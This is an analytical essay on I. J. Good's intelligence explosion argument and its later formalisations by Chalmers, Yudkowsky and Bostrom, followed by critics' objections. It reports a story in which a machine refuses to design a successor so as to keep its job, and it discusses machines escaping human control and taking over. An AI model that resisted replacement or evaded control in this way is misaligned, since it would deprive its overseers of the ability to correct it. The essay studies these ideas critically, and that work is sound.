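# I. J. Good's 1965 intelligence explosion argument and how it has been read since

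## What Good argued in 1965 and how his view changed

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by each machine designing a more capable successor. The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) gave the idea its name. Good broke German naval codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, then joined the group building early computers in Manchester. From 1967 he taught statistics at Virginia Tech. He set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. The paper fills pages 31 to 88 of volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, but most later discussion goes back to one paragraph on its third page.

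### The argument step by step

Good begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." The machine must be far better at every intellectual activity than the best person at it. It does not have to outdo a group, such as a laboratory or an industry, because Good compares it only with individuals.

The usual term today is superintelligence, which Bostrom (1997) defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field." His definition is broader than Good's because it allows for cultured brain tissue as well as computers. It is also slightly less demanding, because "practically every" is weaker than Good's "all."

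Good then observes that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine must be better at it than any human. This step is hard to dispute because it follows from the definition. It also shows that the argument needs only a small part of that definition. If a machine far surpassed people at designing intelligent machines but wrote mediocre poetry, it would not meet Good's definition, but his argument would apply to it equally well.

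Good then says that such a machine could design even better machines. He does not explain why, but one possible reason is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer working on the same problem should produce a more intelligent one. This requires that a machine more intelligent than the first be possible and that the extra design skill be enough to build it, both of which Good takes for granted.

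He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make." By "need," Good means that people would no longer have to invent, because the machines could invent whatever people wanted, and do it better. He is not predicting that people will stop inventing or lose the ability to do so. The sentence continues with a condition about control, which many later writers have cut.

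### What Good left unsaid

An intelligence explosion requires repeated improvement, in which the first machine designs a better second, the second a better third, and so on. Good defined the first machine as better than human designers, which supports only the first round. In the second round, the new machine must improve on its own design, and being better than humans does not guarantee that it can.

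The gains also must not shrink too quickly. Suppose that intelligence has a numerical scale, that the first redesign adds 10 points, and that each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is then 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, which stays below 20. The machines would keep improving forever, but there would be no explosion. If every redesign added 10 points, intelligence would grow without limit, and if every redesign multiplied intelligence by the same factor, it would grow exponentially. Good gives no argument for any of these patterns over the others.

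Good also doesn't estimate in the 1965 paragraph how long one round of improvement would take, although the word "explosion" suggests speed. Twenty rounds would take less than five months if each took a week, but a century if each took five years because new factories had to be built and new hardware tested. People living through the slower version might see it as ordinary progress.

Good did notice that a machine able to design a better one might choose not to. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do so because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that this difficulty could be overcome, even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition." The process could therefore happen through one machine that keeps rebuilding itself as well as through a series of separate machines.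 Later writers call both routes recursive self-improvement.

Good's reply answers the story, but it does not cover every machine that worries about being replaced. A machine that objected just as much to being changed beyond recognition would have the same grounds to refuse. Good also does not consider here that people might decline to ask for a better machine or try to forbid one.

### The control proviso

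In Good's full sentence, the claim about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Taken literally, this odd condition requires the machine to explain to people how to control it, not that they know how before they build it. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book about the dangers of advanced AI, reads the clause the same way. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he writes that Good did not believe people would even know how to keep such a machine under control.

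This is circular, because people would be relying on the machine's advice about how to control it before they had any independent way to tell whether the advice was honest. The machine would already have to be somewhat docile, and Good does not explain how it would become so. The closest he comes is when he predicts that people will teach the machine much as they teach a child, through positive and negative reinforcement, but he offers this as a way for it to learn what words mean, not as a way to make it obedient.

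Good's proviso that the machine be docile applies only to his claim about the "last invention", not to the explosion. On his reasoning, the explosion would go ahead even if the machine were not docile. People would then need at least one more invention, a means of control, and would have to devise it while facing a machine cleverer than they are.

Barrat points out that writers who quote the paragraph usually drop this clause. The philosopher David Chalmers dropped it in the 2010 paper that rebuilt Good's paragraph as a formal argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about AI risk since around 2000, dropped it in a 2013 paper on how an intelligence explosion might unfold. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, also ends the quotation at "need ever make." Good himself leaves the clause out when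 he restates the claim in his conclusions, some forty-five pages later.

Leaving out Good's proviso about control doesn't affect the question Chalmers and Yudkowsky were asking, which was whether an explosion would happen at all, because the proviso is not one of the argument's premises. Both also address control in their own work. But the cut changes how Good comes across. He seems to promise unconditionally that people will need to invent nothing more after the first ultraintelligent machine, when he actually made this depend on a condition that nobody knew how to meet, then or for decades afterwards.

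Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the term "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, kept the proviso in but still found Good too calm. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he objects that Good does not pursue the "most disturbing consequences" of the idea, since a machine of the kind Good describes would not be anybody's tool. Vinge is right that Good does not pursue these consequences, but Good does raise them a few lines later, in the middle of a discussion about money.

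### The rest of the paper

The famous paragraph belongs to a short section on whether the machine would be worth its price. Good expected the first one to be extremely expensive, so he measured its value against an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain." He suggested a value of one "megakeynes," a million times that of Keynes, because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. In the next sentence he allowed that the human race might instead become redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle one when it became obsolete.

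Good was uncertain whether the explosion's value would be positive or negative, so it might be an enormous loss. This makes it hard to agree with Barrat that Good regarded the explosion as an inescapable and beneficial milestone.

Good estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes," or about 100 million pounds, and joked that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

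The same section contains an assumption that matters more than the sums. B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good accepted that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that, if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He gave no reason for the figure of two, but it implies that the explosion would come soon after the first machine of human ability. If ultraintelligence cost a thousand times as much, human-level machines might exist for a long time before an intelligence explosion.

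The paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good never says what threatens human survival. Barrat suggests the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which is plausible because Good drafted the paper within months of the Cuban missile crisis. The only hint in the paper is Good's remark that the machines might solve the problems created by "microbes and men" as well as those the machines create themselves.

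Most of the remaining pages are about the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly," a large group of neurons that fire together. Good added smaller groups to this theory, which he called subassemblies, and said that different assemblies share them. When an assembly stops firing, some of its subassemblies stay active for up to about ten seconds, which makes related assemblies more likely to fire next. Good used this to explain how one thought calls up another and what it means for a person to understand a statement.

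The theory had an engineering purpose, since Good was writing about how to build a very expensive machine economically. If every proposition could be worded in a hundred ways, a memory that stored wordings would need 10,000 links for each link between two meanings. A machine that stored meanings would therefore be far cheaper to build.

Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry," with millions of units working in parallel, and that it would need to handle ordinary language with ease. He thought tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. Apart from the radios, his description resembles the leading AI systems of 2026, which are very large artificial neural networks that work in natural language. Developers train them partly by reinforcement. The resemblance does not support the explosion argument, which does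 not depend on how the first machine is built.

His prediction about timing was much worse. In his conclusions, which he labeled as primarily his own opinions, Good called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his judgment of how hard the problem was, and perhaps against the easy doubling from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence. The missed date doesn't weaken the paragraph itself, which gives no date and concerns only what would follow if such a machine existed.

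### Before and after 1965

Good had written about the explosion before 1965, and in the paper he refers readers to some of his earlier publications, including a book review from 1951. Others had had similar ideas. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lukeprog's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk quotes lectures from 1949 in which the mathematician John von Neumann considered machines that build other machines. Von Neumann thought that below a "critical size" each machine could produce only simpler ones, while above it the process could become "explosive." Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would probably not take long to overtake human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Good's contribution was to say plainly that the process would be driven by the machine's ability to design machines, which is one of the things it does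 better than people.

Good gave his own first full version of the argument in a December 1958 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture deals with the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and the explosion appears only on the last page. Good asks the reader to imagine a machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, that is capable of designing a better one. An "explosion" follows, and people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer have to work. The result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the situation. Good says the important thing is to give them "the aim of serving human beings."

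This argument is better than the more famous one in two respects. It sets a lower threshold, since the machine only has to be good enough at design and need not surpass everybody at everything. It also addresses speed. Good expected "only a very short transition period" between the world having no such machine and having large numbers of superb ones, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size.

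That reason explains why useful machines might arrive suddenly, but not why each machine would design the next one quickly. Good concluded from it that researchers should also try to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers, because progress there would be more gradual, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

The lecture also contains Good's first forecast. He thought it more likely than not that someone would develop a really useful artificial brain within the next hundred years. If someone did, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between the early 1970s and the late 1980s.

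In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good again expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and he proposed an association to deal with the dangers. lukeprog quotes his reasoning that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the repercussions would be so great, for good or ill, that it was not too early to consider them. Good hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He did not think that a switch on the power supply would be a sufficient safeguard, and he looked to the machine's motivation instead. He had raised this concern in 1959, but he was now less confident that giving the machine the right aim would be enough.

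In 1982 Good took up a harder version of the problem. To design an ethical machine, people might first have to settle what ethics requires, and philosophers had not managed this in 2,500 years. He raised the possibility, which he said "cannot be ruled out", of building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems. This has the same weakness as the control proviso, because both rely on the machine for something its builders would want before they switched it on.

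The last and bleakest statement comes from a biography that the IEEE Computer Society asked Good to write when it gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. He wrote it playfully, in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. His assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it. Good recalls that he opened the 1965 paper, written during the Cold War, by saying that survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He now suspects that "survival" should be "extinction." He thinks international competition makes it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and writes of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

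Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is plainly true of that opening sentence. It is less of a reversal of Good's views as a whole, since he had named extermination as a possible outcome nearly forty years earlier. He also did not withdraw the idea of an intelligence explosion, and still expected machines to outgrow human control. His reason for pessimism was new. Good had earlier thought the danger lay in the machine's aims and in whether it was docile, but in 1998 he placed it among the people building the machines, who might see the risk perfectly well and still be unable to stop while their rivals carried on. He did not develop the thought, and a few sentences in an unread biography are weak evidence of how firmly he held it.

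## How Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom rebuilt the argument

For more than forty years after Good's paper, most discussion of his argument took place outside universities, in internet forums and popular books. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called this a shame and guessed that academics had avoided the idea because it seemed speculative. He rebuilt Good's paragraph as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. In 2013, Yudkowsky published a technical report that treated the explosion as a problem in economics, and in 2014 Bostrom gave a simple equation for its speed.

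### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers defines three levels of machine. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues from three premises, each of which holds only "absent defeaters":

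1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. He deliberately uses loose dates, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades, so the argument is compatible with human-level AI being a hundred years away. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

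Good took the first human-level machine more or less for granted. Chalmers gives two reasons to expect one. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster.

Chalmers argues that AI will lead to AI+ because people will probably build AI by a method they can keep improving. If a machine learns, for example, its builders can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. Not every method allows this. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but having better sex does not make the resulting children more intelligent. Brain emulation may have the same limitation, since a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. For this step, Good had relied on his guess that an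 ultraintelligent machine would cost only twice as much as an ordinary one.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on research, and a machine's decision that a successor is not in its interests. Chalmers thinks the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen is that people or machines choose against it. But when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. Good had reached much the same view of international competition in 1998.

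Chalmers counts only obstacles to using an ability as defeaters. If machines lack the ability to design better machines, that makes one of the premises false and doesn't count as a defeater. If anything that prevents superintelligence counted, the argument would be empty, because its conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

### The proportionality thesis

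Good's paragraph was about the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supports this step by mathematical induction, which proves something about every member of a series by proving it for the first and showing that if it holds for one member, it holds for the next. The first AI+ machine, AI1, is more intelligent than its creator, AI0, by some amount, δ. AI0 built AI1, and AI1 is the better designer, so AI1 should be able to build an AI2 that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. The same reasoning leads from AI2 to AI3, and eventually to AI++.

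Chalmers fills the first gap in Good's argument by comparing each machine with its builder, whether human or machine. The comparison therefore applies to every later round of design.

The argument works only if the extra intelligence makes the machine a sufficiently better designer. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

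Whether the machines reach superintelligence depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose that each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, and that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure that Chalmers uses as an example. Starting from the human level, the 49th generation would be the first to pass that threshold, at about 107 times human intelligence (1.1 to the power of 49). Now suppose that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Even endless redesign would then yield a total gain of only about 21%. Because both series begin with a 10% gain, an observer who saw only the first machine could not tell which series it belonged to.

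The percentages also depend on how people measure intelligence. Steady 10% gains on one scale become ever smaller percentage gains on a logarithmic version of that scale. Chalmers accepts this and replies that the argument is interesting only for scales that match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. He also points out that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

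Chalmers's positive evidence is thin. He expects a 10% rise in intelligence to bring intellectual breakthroughs, which could make the next rise much larger than 10%. His example is that a fairly small gap in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance." Thorstad (2022) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case, and says that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle that could make the thesis false.

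Two years later, after 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and on the "structure of intelligence space." He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the thesis. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came close, objecting that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because a machine counts as the next in the series only if it is better than the last by at least δ. He is right about the definitions, but they cannot guarantee that there will always be a next machine, so he still needs the proportionality thesis.

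A teacher in the audience at a talk Chalmers gave in Berkeley made the difficulty clearer with a parody of Good. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This reasoning has the same form as Good's, yet few people would expect a teaching explosion. Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain limits what pupils can become. Machine designers may be able to escape that limit because they can change the hardware and architecture of what they design, but Good's paragraph does not include this point about machines.

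### Doing without "intelligence"

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing, or that it makes sense to compare humans and machines by it. Chalmers therefore offers a second version of the argument that uses two capacities, G and H, instead of the word "intelligence".

G is self-amplifying, in that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. Programming ability might be an example, if better programmers can write programs that are themselves better programmers. H is something people care about, such as the ability to do science, and a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then G and H will both explode unless there are defeaters.

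The link between G and H can be quite weak. Science might become 100 times better only when programming becomes 1,000 times better. If programming improves by 10% per generation, science then takes 73 generations to improve that much, instead of 49. This version also covers the earlier example of a machine that designs brilliantly but writes mediocre poetry. Chalmers adds that G need not produce H directly. A brilliant designer might be no happier than anyone else but could still create happy systems.

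Chalmers's second version has the same main difficulty as the first. To call a capacity "self-amplifying" is to apply the proportionality thesis to that one capacity, so someone who expects diminishing returns to intelligence can expect diminishing returns to programming ability too. But the dispute no longer depends on a definition of intelligence, and people can study particular capacities to see whether they amplify themselves.

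### A separate explosion in speed

Chalmers also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion," which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose processor speed doubles every two years, and machines of human ability take over designing processors. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... adds up to four years, by which point speed would have passed every finite level. Such growth is called a finite-time singularity, though Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would keep speed finite.

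These machines only have to do the same thinking as a human in less time. The speed explosion and the intelligence explosion could happen separately, but they reinforce each other if each generation is both faster and more intelligent. The speed explosion gives a reason for the rounds of improvement to get shorter, which Good's paragraph lacked. But it assumes that the whole design cycle speeds up along with the designers. If a new processor needs a new factory, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster may still have to wait for the factory to be built.

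### Yudkowsky's return on investment

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) begins with a machine that builds a smarter version of itself, a route Good had mentioned only in passing. Yudkowsky then broadens the idea to include an AI rewriting its own code, writing a successor, building a better chip factory or earning money to rent more servers. He counts all of these as self-improvement because each adds to the problem-solving ability available for the next round.

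Yudkowsky treats the argument as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. He illustrates these returns with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942.

Each neutron in a reactor can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth rate therefore depends on both k and the generation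 time, which is how long one neutron takes to produce the next.

For a machine, k is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces. In the series where each gain is half the one before, k is one half. Software improvements can be "prompt," in reactor terms, while improvements that need a new chip factory are delayed. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only as a simple example of a process that feeds on its own output, and does not claim that minds behave like uranium. He sets out three cases.

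If k is less than 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle." Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance, so the return on work w might grow only as the logarithm of w. Suppose an AI puts in 1,000 units of work and gets back their base-10 logarithm, which is 3. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the return to about 3.001, and after that it barely moves. Even millions of machines as clever as von Neumann would then achieve little more than one. Chess offers some support, because exponentially more computing power has given a fixed chess program only linear gains in its rating. But in the years before 2013, chess algorithms improved much faster than chess hardware, which suggests that an AI could invest in things other than computing power.

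If k is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion." The world economy already behaves roughly like this. Billions of people invent things and reinvest the proceeds, and the economy has grown more or less exponentially for decades. A few AI systems would contribute little compared with everyone else, so growth would speed up gradually as machine labor became cheaper. Yudkowsky attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but warns that he has not confirmed the attribution. Hanson predicted that the economy might eventually double every month to every year.

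If prompt k is well above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky argues for this case from human evolution. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, evolution should have taken far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not take ten times as long, although the gain in what the species could do was large. Humans then invented farming, science and computers, but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so its abilities should grow much faster than human abilities have.

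The evolutionary half of this argument is evidence against a fizzle below the human level, but it does not show what happens above that level or that engineers would find the same steps easy. Yudkowsky calls his summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified" and discusses separately how the difficulty of evolving something relates to the difficulty of engineering it. The other half is stronger, since humans have been unable to redesign their own brains. But how much that ability is worth depends on k, the value the argument was meant to establish.

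Yudkowsky leans toward expecting an explosion but treats the question as open. Nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium, which he knew well enough to predict when his reactor would become self-sustaining. Yudkowsky asks each side to write down how returns change with investment and to say which historical observations would prove its version wrong. He leaves out the possibility that an AI won't want to improve or that governments will prevent it, much as Chalmers set aside defeaters. He does this so that a skeptic can't say that monitoring will prevent an explosion and then, when someone doubts the monitoring, reply that an explosion is impossible anyway.

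Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, makes the broader claim that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Stated that way, the claim could be true whether such a system came from an intelligence explosion or from ordinary human research.

### Bostrom's equation

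In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human ability to superintelligence. He calls this rise the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He proposes that

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort one unit of improvement requires. The system's rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Bostrom says the equation is only qualitative until someone finds a way to measure the quantities in it.

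The effort to improve the system comes from the people on the project, the rest of the world and the system itself. At first, people supply nearly all of it. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system begins to supply most of it. Good's paragraph leaves out the earlier period, when people and machines share the work.

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. The project could buy more computers and run more copies. A machine that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at computer speed, could absorb the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Or researchers might be missing a single idea, and their machine could leap past the human level when they found it.

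These reasons depend on how people build the first such machine. The reading argument applies only if the machine reaches human level before it has read much, but today's developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the start. Bostrom also concedes that if the machine already needed expensive supercomputers, buying a thousand times more computing power would be difficult.

The simplest case is a system that does all the work of improving itself. Let I be its intelligence and R its recalcitrance, and suppose that its optimization power equals I. Then dI/dt = I/R. If R is constant, I = A·e^(t/R), where A is the starting level. Intelligence then grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 0.69 × R, which could be seconds or decades depending on R. If R instead rose in proportion to I, intelligence would grow only linearly.

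Bostrom's best-known example is more dramatic. Suppose that people supply a constant amount of effort, c, and that the system doubles in capability every 18 months, roughly as computers did with faster chips and better software. If constant effort produces growth in proportion to I, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. Now let the system add its own effort, I, to the human effort. The equation becomes

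dI/dt = r(c + I)I

Set c and the starting value of I to 1, so that the system contributes exactly as much as the people do, and set r to ln 2/18 per month to match the earlier doubling time. The solution is

I = 2^(t/18) ÷ (2 − 2^(t/18))

where t is in months. Intelligence doubles after about 7.5 months, doubles again 4.7 months later and then again after another 2.7. At 18 months the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and intelligence becomes infinite. Bostrom gives the same 7.5 and 18 months, and says that intelligence has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months, which is 17.97 to two decimal places. In reality, he notes, physical limits would end the growth before then.

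It is easy to read this as showing what happens once a machine helps to improve itself, but the falling recalcitrance matters just as much. The same equation can be solved with only one of the two changes:

| Who does the work | Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Falls as 1/I | 18 months | About 15 years |
| People and the system | Constant | 10.5 months | About 13 years |
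| People and the system | Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |

The system's own effort shortens the thousandfold rise by less than two years if improvements stay equally hard to find. That effort produces the 18-month singularity only if improvements also keep getting easier to find. Bostrom takes the pattern of easier improvements from the history of computing, assuming that the effort behind that progress was roughly constant. Thorstad disputes that assumption. Bostrom offers the example only as an illustration. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, but that a slow one "cannot be excluded."

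### What they kept from Good and what they added

All three keep Good's central idea that intelligence can be used to create more intelligence, and that a machine able to do this could leave people far behind. They also share his argument's biggest uncertainty, which Good didn't state because he treated the favorable answer as given. Chalmers describes it as whether design ability keeps pace with intelligence, Yudkowsky as whether k stays above 1, and Bostrom as whether recalcitrance rises faster than optimization power.

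Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom add ways for the explosion to fail. Good's argument has only one outcome, but in their versions the equations that produce an explosion can also produce steady growth or a fizzle if one assumption changes. They also treat speed as a separate question, so a critic can accept that machines will improve themselves and still deny that it will happen quickly.

Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom each make an argument that depends on a quantity they did not measure, and none concludes, as Good did, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers thinks people should take the hypothesis very seriously, Yudkowsky asks for more research, and Bostrom allows for a takeoff that lasts decades.

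## The premises critics dispute

Chalmers had hoped that a formal argument would make skeptics say which premise they rejected. But in his reply to the 26 commentaries on his paper, he counted about seven authors who firmly rejected an intelligence explosion, and only three of them engaged with his premises in detail. Later critics have been more specific. Some of the premises they dispute are essential to an explosion, while others affect only how fast it would happen or what form it would take.

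### Intelligence as a single quantity

Good's claim that machines would leave human intelligence "far behind" assumes that people can compare the two. The comparison is easy if the machine is better at everything, as his definition requires, but much harder if it beats every human at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do.

Thorstad lists the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn among those who doubted that general intelligence is a coherent concept. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so human-centered that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so explosive growth in it would matter a great deal. This is a good answer to the charge that the conclusion would be unimportant, but it does not show that one scale can rank every kind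 of mind.

Other commentators feared that AI would leave out something essential to human intelligence, such as understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that one can run the same argument with "understanding" in place of "intelligence", and that people could give an AI a robot body and a society to live in. The first reply only rewords the premises, and someone would still have to show that a system with more understanding can build one with even more. Under the second, a machine may take years to train because it has to grow up in a society.

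*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* raises a more recent objection, that AI intelligence is not a single linear quantity. On this view, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and such failures alone don't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. An excellent IQ test score is also no evidence of broad ability. This makes it hard to say when a machine has passed the human level, which is where Chalmers's argument begins.

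The AI researcher François Chollet separates intelligence from skill. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency," meaning how efficiently a person or machine learns to do something new. A machine's skill at chess is a poor guide to its intelligence, because developers can raise that skill with more training data. If Chollet is right, successive machines could master more and more tasks without becoming more intelligent, so rising test scores would not show that an explosion had begun.

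An intelligence explosion could happen even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. It requires only one ability that machines can use to build successors with more of that ability, as in Chalmers's version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence." The ability to design AI may be enough. Good's broader claim that human intelligence would be left far behind is harder to defend, because a machine could become extraordinary at designing AI systems and remain a poor judge of people. Anyone who rejects a single scale should therefore expect an explosion, if one happens, to improve some abilities much more than others.

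### Whether more intelligent systems are better designers

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person confuses intelligence with design ability. He argues that Turing was far better at designing intelligent machines than many people of the same period who had greater intelligence.

Chalmers could avoid the confusion by talking only about design ability, but Thorstad thinks the example would then fail for two other reasons. It is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing's achievements suggest that his own design ability was far above average, so the example does not show a small difference in ability having large effects.

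Thorstad is right about the example, but his objection does less to weaken Good's argument, because Good defines the first machine as a better designer than any human. The difficulty comes next, when that machine has to build a better designer than itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement as an increase in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance on tasks. A successor that is better at chess or medicine does not meet that definition unless it is also better at making successors.

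The machine could try to improve its successor's design ability directly, and would have good reason to if its goal were to continue the process. If it cannot, the explosion fails. People might get one generation of superb machines, but further progress would then depend on something other than machines becoming better designers.

Some critics go further and doubt that any system could design one more intelligent than itself. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that people would first need complete knowledge of themselves and a complete psychology of thought. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution and machine learning can produce abilities that their designers do not fully understand. Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine that computes things no ordinary computer can. Chalmers answered that intelligence varies enormously among systems of the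 same computational class. If human brains compute nothing that an ordinary computer could not, then mice and Einstein belong to the same class, and that class may also include systems far more intelligent than Einstein.

### Alexander's theorem

In the most precise argument of this kind, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) proves mathematically that under certain conditions a designer must be more intelligent than the machine it designs.

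His measure of intelligence uses the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually much larger ordinals. Computer programs can serve as names for many of these. A program that prints nothing is a name for 0. A program that prints only names of ordinals is a name for the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal whose name it prints. So a program that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is a name for ω.

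Alexander suggests that finding names for ever larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalize. He therefore defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which the agent knows a name. The agents are idealized and have unlimited time to work out what they know.

Suppose that agent A knows the code of agent B and also knows that B is truthful. The proof then has three steps:

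1. Because A knows B's code, A can write a program that prints every program B knows to be a name of an ordinal.
2. Because A knows that B is truthful, A knows that all the printed programs really are names of ordinals.
3. A program that prints only names is itself a name for a larger ordinal. A therefore knows a name for an ordinal larger than any that B can name.

By Alexander's measure, A is more intelligent than B, so if A designed B, the explosion has failed in the first round. He also proves a result that doesn't mention intelligence: there can be no infinite chain of agents in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next, because no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever. He concludes that an explosion, "if not ruled out," is at least not a foregone conclusion.

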